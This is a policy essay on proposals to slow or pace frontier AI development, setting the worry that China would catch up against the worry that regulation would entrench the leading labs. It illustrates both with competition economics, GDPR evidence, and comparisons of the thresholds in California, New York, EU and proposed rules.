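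The lead is now much closer to seven months than to two years. With no stored progress, a lead of *L* months would last through a pause of *L*/*r* months, where *r* is China's speed as a fraction of the leaders' normal speed. A seven-month lead would last seven months if China moved at the leaders' normal speed, about nine at the recent pace of Chinese open-weight models, and about thirteen if Parrack's compute figures are a good guide to China's speed on its own.

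Amodei wants an extra year or two. Companies could gain one year without falling behind only if *r* were below about 0.6, and two years only if it were below 0.3. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", but his own limit allows companies to use up the whole lead. They could keep a substantial part of it only if China slowed down too.

##### Slowing China down

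To address that, Amodei wants the United States to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In a paper on competition with China in 2028, Anthropic likewise argues that democracies already have a large lead in compute and mainly need to avoid helping China catch up. These measures could reduce *r*, but would do little about the chips China already has.

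Export controls could also make an agreement less likely. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei wanted cooperation with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Export controls help the United States slow down without an agreement, but China has less reason to negotiate if the United States intends to stay ahead whatever China does.

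On 6 December Amodei wrote that the United States should pause only if China did too. He rated the chance of China joining a global pause as "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). He thought a global slowdown was more realistic, with democracies constraining China through export and security measures, and China limiting its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's power. Tegmark made the same prediction about the party in 2023. China may well restrain some kinds of AI for that reason, but the party may also fear an American lead.

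##### Does the United States need a lead in models?

Parrack argues that the United States can accept a slower pace because its main advantage is computing power. He estimates that it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, while Freedom Frequency puts the figure at seven. With nine times the compute, the United States could run roughly nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces, even if China's models were equally good.

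His version of pacing limits the compute that companies use for research while letting them keep serving customers. If China put half its compute into research, the United States could match that with about an eighteenth of its own and have 17 times as much as China left for everything else. If American companies used more compute for research than China did, they might extend their lead while moving much more slowly than they do now.

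This is the best reply to the China objection so far, but it compares whole countries, and American compute is divided among several rival companies. If four companies shared it equally and China combined all of its compute in one project, each American company would have only 2.25 times as much as the Chinese project. On Parrack's estimate of how compute affects research, the American speed advantage would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5, and a seven-month lead would cover a pause of about ten months instead of thirteen. Parrack considers this possibility, as well as the failure of export controls.

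Bauschard questions whether a lead in models matters as much as Amodei assumes. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But a country with a slightly worse model might have better factories, more drones or more engineers, and a small lead on a benchmark could disappear with the next release. He also warns that China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it expected the United States to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Even so, a large lead in cyber offense could matter immediately, without any new factories.

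The objection is much weaker against ordinary safety rules than against a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the main safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, while America has a tenfold advantage in compute. It also points out that most people who want a full pause want China to join. PauseAI, one of the most radical campaign groups, mainly asks for an international treaty.

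##### How long a slowdown needs to be

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would use up some of the American lead before anyone knew whether China would agree. But American negotiators could point to a pause already under way, which might be more convincing than a promise.

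Lifland disagrees with Amodei mostly about how much time safety requires. The United States might get close to the shorter end of Amodei's year or two on its own if export controls worked and the labs stopped most copying and theft. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. No plausible value of *r* would extend a seven-month lead to that length, so a slowdown that long would need China's agreement.

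## The entrenchment argument: does slowing the frontier protect the leaders?

If China and every other country joined a slowdown, the catch-up argument would lose most of its force. The entrenchment argument would get stronger, because nobody could then overtake the companies already in front. It rests on four mechanisms, and a proposal can set off one of them without the others:

| Mechanism | What has to be true | 2023 letter | Amodei's 2026 plan |
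|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen frontier: leaders keep selling their models while nobody may surpass them | No follower matches the leaders in time, or customers stay with them anyway | Yes | Only while a rule holds a challenger back |
| Compliance costs: rules weigh more on small firms | The rules reach small firms, and complying is expensive next to training | Not from the pause itself, but possibly from the audits and liability rules it also asked for | Possibly |
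| Rule-writing: leaders help set the standards | Regulators rely on the leaders, whose interests differ from the public's | Partly | Yes |
| Open-weight limits: rules remove the cheapest rivals | Customers see open-weight models as substitutes, and the rules reach them | No | Probably, for very capable models |

The 2023 pause itself required no license, and a lab could have complied by not training a more powerful model. But the letter also called for outside audits, new regulators and liability rules, which could have brought compliance costs, and for the labs to help write the safety protocols. The Future of Life Institute's policy paper, published three weeks later, added certification and risk assessments. The employees' July 2026 statement calls for none of these measures, only for tools.

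### Why a company might want regulation

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) explains why companies, which usually complain about regulation, might ask for it. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, treated regulation as something an industry gets from politicians in exchange for votes and money. A few companies with a lot at stake will organize to get it, but millions of consumers will not organize to stop it, because each loses only a little. Economists call it regulatory capture when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

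Stigler thought that any industry with enough political power would try to control who could enter it. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since the board's creation in 1938. He also expected industries to seek rules against substitutes for their products and in favor of complements. Butter producers, for instance, want less margarine and more bread.

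Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains why a leader might welcome a rule that costs it money too. If smaller rivals keep the leader's price down, anything that makes the rivals more expensive lets the leader charge more. For a leader that sells *q* units before and after the rule, profit changes by:

$$\Delta \pi = q(\Delta p - \Delta c)$$

Here Δ*p* is the rise in the leader's price and Δ*c* is the rise in its cost per unit. Suppose the leader sells 100 units at $10 each and each costs $6 to make, for a profit of $400. A new rule adds 20 cents to its unit cost and $2 to its rivals', and the market price rises by $1.50. The leader's profit on the same 100 units rises to $530, even if every rival stays in business. If the price rises by only 10 cents, its profit falls to $390.

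The price will rise substantially only if rivals' products are good substitutes for the leader's. A company whose model is far ahead has little competition to suppress, so a costly rule mostly adds to its own expenses. The strategy is most profitable in a close race, or for everyday tasks that a cheaper model can do almost as well.

### A frozen frontier

The 2023 pause would have protected OpenAI slightly in this way, and OpenAI would have given up little in return. No rival matched GPT-4 within six months anyway, so OpenAI would have benefited only later, from a delay of at most six months to Google's Gemini Ultra.

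A much longer freeze could do the leaders more harm than good. Followers would reach the limit, and several companies would then sell equally good models and compete mostly on price. The original leaders would still have more customers, but would keep them only if switching were inconvenient.

There is a little evidence on how loyal those customers are. After the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere reported a surge of interest from businesses and governments, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. That interest may not have led to sales, and Cohere had an incentive to publicize it. Still, the episode suggests that a government can help a leader's rivals by blocking the leader's sales, which the 2023 letter did not propose.

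The usual reply to the entrenchment argument is that the leaders bear the cost of slowing down. Huamani quotes Altman as saying that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) "have significant costs" but that pacing is worth it. But a joint halt would also save each leader the price of its next big training run while existing models continued to bring in revenue. That could suit a company that has only just become profitable, as Anthropic had when it was preparing to sell shares.

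But Karpf also points out that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. The company could hardly reach a market that size with today's models, so a long freeze would cost its shareholders much of the growth they had paid for. The leaders gain most from a halt that delays a challenger but ends soon enough to preserve that growth.

#### The critics of 2023

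The best-known reply to the 2023 letter on concentrated power came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models that the Future of Life Institute had cited. They rejected the letter within days, but for a different reason. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wanted regulators to require transparency and accountability and to end exploitative labor practices, according to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*.

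Bender had already written on Twitter that the real harms were "about concentration of power in the hands of people" and about damage to society and the environment (quoted in Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*). On this view, AI companies were already accumulating power and the letter drew attention away from it. This is more a complaint about priorities than a prediction about competition, because it could be true even if a pause had left every company's market share unchanged. Of the four, only Mitchell worked for an AI company, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and benefits when people use them.

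Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, discussed the pause in public that April. LeCun called a delay to research "a new wave of obscurantism". He accepted that a very small number of companies would gain power and influence from AI, but he wanted to regulate products and leave research alone. Ng did not think competing labs could be made to slow down, and he thought a pause imposed by law would be worse.

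The pause would have restricted training and left products on sale, roughly the opposite of what LeCun wanted. That combination lets an incumbent profit from a halt in frontier development. LeCun and Ng did not develop this argument. They objected mainly that a pause would hold back useful technology to prevent a danger they considered far-fetched.

Both had commercial reasons to oppose a pause. Meta was behind OpenAI and had just begun sharing LLaMA with researchers. Ng ran Landing AI, which helps companies use computer vision, and his AI Fund backs start-ups that build on other people's models. Such businesses do better when models keep getting better and cheaper.

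### Compliance costs

Some compliance costs are the same for companies of any size. If audits and risk assessments cost $20 million a year (an illustrative figure), they would take 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026, but 10% of the revenue of a company with $200 million in sales. Delay is also harder on a small company. If testing held up its only product for 90 days, a start-up spending $50 million a month would need another $150 million from investors, while a leader could fund itself from sales of its previous model.

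Supporters of regulation have two good replies. The first is that only the largest developers would have to comply. Amodei's rules would apply to companies at or near the frontier, although much depends on where the law draws that line. The second is that the cost of training already keeps most newcomers out. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in 2023 that large-scale models entrench Big Tech because so few companies have the data and computing power to build them. Cohere itself has struggled to keep pace with American leaders that have spent billions on talent, chips and data centers, according to Fortune (2026). If a training run costs $1 billion, spending $20 million on compliance would add only 2% to that cost.

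These replies work well for a start-up that was never going to reach the frontier, but less well for an efficient challenger that gets there cheaply. If better methods cut the cost of a run from $1 billion to $100 million, the same paperwork adds 20% to the cost instead of 2%. Kimi K2.5 beat GPT-4 with about a quarter of its compute, so a smaller company could realistically catch up this way.

#### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

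The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies collect and use personal data. It let economists measure how a costly rule affects competition. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites and recorded which outside vendors each used for services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%, and concentration among the vendors rose by 17%.

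They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the vendors' market shares:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Squaring gives large shares more weight. Suppose one vendor has 60 customers and another has 40, so *H* is 0.52. If they keep 55 and 30, the market has shrunk by 15% and both have lost business, but *H* rises to about 0.54 because the larger vendor lost proportionally less.

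In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect to six months after. Vendors generally lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. A leader can therefore lose business because of a rule and still end up further ahead of its rivals, which weakens the reply that the leaders would be the ones harmed.

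In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied the entry and exit of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and new launches fell by half in the quarters after GDPR took effect. Using a model of how people choose apps and developers decide to launch them, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third, before counting any gain in privacy.

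All three studies rely heavily on comparing the periods before and after the law. This is a particular problem for the app study, because the law applied to the whole store at once, so any other change there in 2018 could explain part of the drop. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that the overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators had watched most closely.

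The comparison with AI is loose. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' data, even a person who makes apps as a hobby, and a compliance cost that would end a hobby app would be trivial to a company training frontier models. The vendor studies are more relevant because the damage came through customers. Websites choosing which vendors to keep were more likely to keep the big ones, perhaps because they trusted them to comply. A bank might likewise choose a model tested by a government agency over one from a small developer exempted by the law. If so, an exemption would save the small developer the cost of compliance but could lose it sales.

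### Who writes the standards

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, published the fullest version of the entrenchment argument the day after Amodei's September essay. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agreed that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over who writes them. He accused a handful of Silicon Valley companies of using fear to win the right to set safety standards for everyone else while deciding how fast the technology moves. He called this "a cartel by any other name", partly because of the antitrust waiver the companies wanted.

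Gomez offered two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognized three credit rating agencies for use in its capital rules and never published criteria for other firms to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and the three later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

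The Commission's policy protected the rating agencies from competition, but not the companies whose bonds they rated. The example is therefore a good warning about AI evaluators, not labs. The equivalent would be a few licensed evaluators that nobody could challenge and that depended on the labs for income. The history is also more complicated than Gomez suggests, because the Commission recognized four more agencies over the years and mergers brought the number back down to three. The car exemption is a closer comparison, since the manufacturers themselves benefited, but it gave them power over dealers and repair shops and did not keep out rival carmakers.

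Gomez has a lot to gain from distrust of the American labs. Cohere sells models to banks, telecommunications companies and defense ministries as an alternative to those labs, and in April 2026 a shareholder of its partner committed $600 million in financing. But he is right that the leaders are closely involved in designing the rules. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could become binding. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the employees' July statement.

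Anthropic even drafted a bill, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later Amodei proposed a federal minimum that left states free to go further in most areas. He may have been responding to criticism, or the draft may never have reflected what he wanted. Either way, Anthropic had written a law that it would have to obey, and outsiders saw the text only because it leaked.

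The leaders can help write a rule without capturing it. Regulators need advice from people who have trained frontier models, and nearly all of those people work for the leaders. Even if Stigler's theory that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit applies to AI, the leaders have so far had little success with this government. Law360 reported that they approached both Congress and federal regulators about an antitrust exemption. The administration, which had already blocked Anthropic's best models in June, accused them of digging a moat. A more sympathetic Congress in January might improve their chances.

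### Limits on open-weight models

Limits on open weights could remove the leaders' cheapest competitors. When a developer publishes a model's weights, any hosting company can run it, and competition among hosts pushes the price down toward the cost of computing. A closed developer has to charge enough to pay for training as well.

Ng made the entrenchment argument central to his case in October 2023, when he told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source." He said they were therefore spreading fear of human extinction, which lobbyists used to argue for damaging laws. Business Insider (2023) reported that Ng thought licensing AI would crush innovation, and that LeCun was making a similar attack on claims of extinction risk.

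The charge fits some companies better than others. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the one-sentence warning about extinction that May, and all three ran companies that sold closed models. But most heads of the largest technology companies played down the danger of extinction, even though several of their companies also sold closed AI products, which counts against the idea that "Big Tech" had a joint plan to scare legislators.

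In November, *Keep Open Source Free!* (Ng, 2023) applied the argument to competition between countries. Generative AI talent and technology are concentrated in the United States, so Ng expected barriers to open source to make it harder for other countries to catch up. Amodei sees keeping authoritarian countries behind as one purpose of export controls and limits on distillation. These measures can protect both American national security and Anthropic's business, and it is hard to design one that protects only national security.

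#### The July open-weights letter

On 24 July 2026, Jensen Huang used his first post on X to promote Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that it came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral.

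They argued that open weights let many organizations build on advanced models without training their own, which creates competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models. They accepted that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they thought that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", and that defenders need models as capable as attackers'. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to treat distillation as a legitimate technique unless someone uses it unlawfully.

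Tom's Hardware pointed out that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft resells OpenAI's through its cloud service. Many of them sell things that people need to use open models. In Stigler's terms, open-weight models are a substitute for what a company like Anthropic sells, but a complement to the Nvidia chips that run them. Both sides therefore want rules that happen to suit their business.

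The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* identified the three biggest non-signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed about a weekend later, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic still had not signed.

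Two of the three leaders publicly opposed early restrictions, which counts against the idea that they were united in wanting to ban open rivals. The evidence is fairly weak, because they gave up nothing by signing and the word "premature" leaves them free to support restrictions later. Cohere also signed, and BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* quotes its warning that without user control the technology would become "just another piece of tech oligarchy control".

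#### Would Amodei's plan stop open source?

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya thought slowing the frontier would protect the leaders. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, he wrote that Amodei's September essay made the case to "stop open source" and concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. Palihapitiya's firm was an early investor in Groq, which makes chips for running AI models, hosts open-weight models and signed the July letter. Some of Amodei's supporters also had interests at stake. Elon Musk quickly said that "Dario is right", and Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers.

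Palihapitiya exaggerated. In July Amodei had called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, but he did not support a blanket ban on open-weight models. Capability thresholds could still have much the same effect as a ban on the most capable open-weight models. A closed developer can satisfy a regulator with safeguards that run on its own servers, such as misuse classifiers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so its developer would have to show that the model was safe without them. Nobody knows how to do that reliably for a model with dangerous skills in hacking or biology.

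Safety is a serious reason to treat open-weight and closed models differently, but the rule would favor closed developers even if safety were its only purpose. Weaker open-weight models could stay on the market, so the leaders would gain mostly in demanding work that only the best models can do.

Mark Zuckerberg made a broader objection on the day the employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, arguing in the Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", as Semafor reported. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* sets out his view that safety rests on a balance of power. In September he distanced Meta from a coordinated slowdown and said it was up to each company to make its own technology safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He expected competition and market forces to push companies to do so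 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026).

Meta trails the three leaders and earns most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to give away the kind of models that Anthropic and OpenAI have to sell. In August it announced that it was opening the weights of its Muse Glimmer model and would soon do the same for a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Free models take business from Meta's rivals and raise the chance of a balance of power that includes Meta. The company was not unanimous, since the chief scientist of its AI division signed the employees' statement.

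Zuckerberg's worry is most convincing if open weights are limited while the frontier is frozen. Open-weight developers would otherwise eventually catch up with the leaders, who would then have to cut their prices. If the limit prevented this, the leaders would face only one another, and they would have one less reason to compete because they had already agreed on how fast to improve their models.

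## How the design of a slowdown decides who gains

The catch-up and entrenchment arguments seem to conflict mostly because they describe different policies. A fixed limit at the frontier lets followers close the gap with the leaders, while a rule that slows everyone equally preserves it.

Three hypothetical developers are enough to compare the designs. The leader has the best model. A domestic start-up sells access to a closed model, and another developer publishes the weights of its models. Both are six months behind the leader. The open-weight developer may be American and bound by US law, or Chinese and mostly not bound by it. All three normally improve by about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier's long-run pace, so six months is worth 7 points. This assumed pace is generous to the followers, since open-weight models have recently gained about 10.5 points a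 year.

### A fixed ceiling

Suppose a law bans training above the leader's present level for a year. The start-up reaches that level after six months and waits out the other six. An American open-weight developer does the same, and anyone can then download a model as good as the leader's. A Chinese open-weight developer keeps training past the limit and finishes the year six months ahead of the leader. People who make the catch-up argument usually have this policy in mind.

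Lawmakers might instead set the ceiling a little above existing models. If the leader could improve for three months before reaching it, the start-up would need nine months to catch up. If the ban lasted six months, the start-up would still be three months behind when it ended.

A ceiling on compute differs from a ceiling on capability because a developer can get more capability out of the same compute. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched xAI's Grok 4 within six months, using roughly 87 times less compute. Both compute figures are uncertain, and Moonshot may have learned a lot from stronger models. Still, a start-up with better methods could legally overtake the leader under a compute ceiling, while under a capability ceiling it could only catch up.

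The tie might not last. When the ceiling lifts, the leader can use the chips and research it has stored (the *s* in the lag formula), and it can probably afford to store more than the start-up.

### An equal cap on everyone's progress

Now suppose that nobody may improve by more than 7 points a year, half the usual pace. The start-up's lag doubles to a year. This design protects the leader more directly than any other here, because the start-up would have to improve faster than the leader to overtake it, and the cap forbids that. If the start-up's researchers found a much better training method, they would have to hold it back.

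A small change in the drafting reverses this. If the cap applies only to the best model in existence, followers can move as fast as they like until they reach it. A follower that is *G* points behind and gains *v* points a year, while the frontier gains *k*, catches up after this many years:

$$t = \frac{G}{v - k}$$

If *G* and *k* are both 7, the start-up catches up in one year if it gains 14 points a year, and in two years if it gains 10.5. Amodei's rules are closer to this version because they would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Their effect would depend largely on whether "near" included a company six months behind.

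Leaders who negotiate the pace among themselves have a reason to prefer the equal cap. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 3 September 2026) called on all frontier labs to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders can verify. The signatories, who sponsored the New York, Illinois and California laws, did not say how the framework should treat a company that reaches the frontier later.

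### Mandatory testing before release

If every developer has to spend two months testing each model before release, all releases come two months later and the lag stays the same. If only the leader has to, the start-up's product is four months behind instead of six. The leader's real advantage shrinks by less than two months, because it can use the untested model internally, including to build the next one. Followers that rely on distillation also gain less, since they cannot copy a model until it is on sale.

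The harm to a start-up depends on how long the tests take. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for an agency that could block an AI model's release, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground unsafe aircraft. He also complains that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. An AI agency would presumably be much faster, but if its reviews took even a tenth as long, a start-up with one product would wait more than eight months for its first sale.

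### A limit on AI-run research

Amodei has proposed that companies wait before using a new frontier model for AI research. If the model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would set the leader back 45 days. The start-up's weaker model would not trigger the rule, so four such waits would use up a six-month lead. If the new model made research only 20% faster, using up that lead would take twelve waits.

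Without any limit, the leader could pull away. If its research ran twice as fast as the start-up's, a gap of six months' work would grow to twelve within half a year. A waiting period limits this advantage, so it is the hardest design to describe as entrenchment.

The wait could also let customers use a model for AI research before its maker is allowed to. Anthropic's own 14-day wait starts when training ends, usually before customers have the model. If a 90-day wait started at the same point and a leading company began selling its model after 30 days, a start-up could pay to use it for AI research during the 60 days when the company itself was not allowed to. Lawmakers could extend the wait to customers, but that would take a tool away from the leader's challengers, and it would be unenforceable for open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines.

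### A restriction on open weights

Restricting open weights does not slow the leader. An American developer of open-weight models above the permitted level would have to keep the weights private and sell access, or stop improving its models. A Chinese developer could keep publishing its weights, although the United States could forbid American companies to host its models.

The start-up might gain if it trains its own closed model, because it would no longer face a free competitor. It might lose if it builds on someone else's open weights, because it would have to train a model from scratch or rent one from a leader. Followers also learn from each other's published models, so a restriction would probably slow most of them and lengthen their lag behind the leaders.

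### How existing laws treat small developers

California, New York and the European Union have all had to decide which developers to exempt from their AI laws. None of these laws requires developers to pause, so they are evidence about exemptions but not about slowdowns.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that every developer above that threshold must publish a transparency report covering matters such as a model's intended uses. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines these as risks of killing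 or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version counted a company as a large developer once it spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. It also covered smaller models distilled from frontier ones at a compute cost above $5 million, and it exempted universities doing academic research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

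The change of test matters greatly to some start-ups. A company that had raised billions and spent $300 million on compute, but had hardly any customers, counted as a large developer under New York's first version. Under the final version it counts as a small one and has only the lighter duties, however dangerous its model is. A revenue threshold protects new entrants well, but it was not designed to identify the riskiest models.

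The EU AI Act sets no revenue threshold for general-purpose models. It presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must then test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. Open-weight developers are exempt from most documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

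| Rule | Compute line (operations) | Size test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Over 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Over 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Over 10²⁵ | None | In force |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Over 10²⁵ | Covers only firms above $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion R&D | Proposal |
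| Sanders–Casar bill, pause | 10²⁵ or more | None | Introduced, not law |

#### Who is above and below the lines

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish their training compute, but their best models are almost certainly over the American line now, since Grok 4 was five times over it in mid-2025. All three companies are also far above $500 million in revenue. GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, fall between the EU and American lines. A new model in that range would face the EU's full duties and none under SB 53. Kimi K2.5 is below both lines, although it is more capable than those three models.

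A start-up six months behind the leader has probably crossed the American compute threshold unless it is unusually efficient. If its revenue is less than $500 million, California would require little of it beyond a transparency report. Even the leaders risk little, since California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate.

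Complying probably costs them little as well. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank, found that the most demanding state bills failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. A rule that copies what the leaders already do costs them almost nothing extra, while a newcomer has to build the same systems from scratch. Such a rule mildly raises rivals' costs, though the two tiers limit this effect.

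#### What happens as training gets cheaper

Training gets cheaper in two ways, with opposite effects on these laws. The first is a fall in the price of each operation, which lets more small companies afford to cross a compute threshold. If a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million today and the price halves every two years, it will cost $25 million in four years. The revenue threshold would still protect American start-ups, but the EU's duties would apply to much smaller companies than they do now.

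Better methods also reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability. If that number halves every *h* years, a capability that takes *C* operations today falls below a threshold *T* after:

$$t = h \log_2\left(\frac{C}{T}\right)$$

For a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, with *h* set at one year for illustration, that is 2.3 years for the American threshold and 5.6 years for the European one. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 in six months with training compute below both thresholds. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that a compute threshold might miss some powerful models. An efficient challenger escapes the rules, which is good for competition but bad for safety.

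### Anthropic's June 2026 testing proposal

In June Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a plan for compulsory testing that covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would include rich companies with no customers, which New York's revenue threshold leaves out. A start-up that spent $600 million a year and earned little would be exempt even if it had the best model in the world.

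Covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. The Anthropic plan offers lawmakers several ways to stop an unsafe model, including fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixes the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. A regulator might have to go to court first. These powers all apply to deployment, so the leader could keep training. The exempt start-up would face no delay, and its products might catch up slightly with the leader's.

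Large open-weight developers would do worse. The agency could act if a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe "as deployed", even after taking "active safeguards into account". An open-weight developer cannot count on users to keep its safeguards in place. If Amazon's Ergo took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the rule would be hard on Ergo but would not cover Kimi K2.5.

Followers could also lose from the reporting channels Anthropic wants, which covered developers would use to tell the agency and each other about distillation attacks. The reports would help the leaders block copying, which would lower the followers' speed *r*. An exempt start-up would not be part of the exchange.

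The exemption could also shrink. The agency would review the criteria every year, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* noted that Anthropic expects to move from compute to capability thresholds as dangerous models get cheaper to train. A capability threshold would cover models like Kimi K2.5 only if lawmakers also dropped the size test, and then every start-up with a model above the threshold would have to comply.

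### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

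The pause sets a fixed compute ceiling at less than half of what GPT-4 took. The leader would have to stop, as would any start-up already above the ceiling. A developer as efficient as Moonshot could continue below it and get close to last year's frontier. A Chinese developer would not have to stop at any level of compute, though the department would have to work with the State Department towards an international ban.

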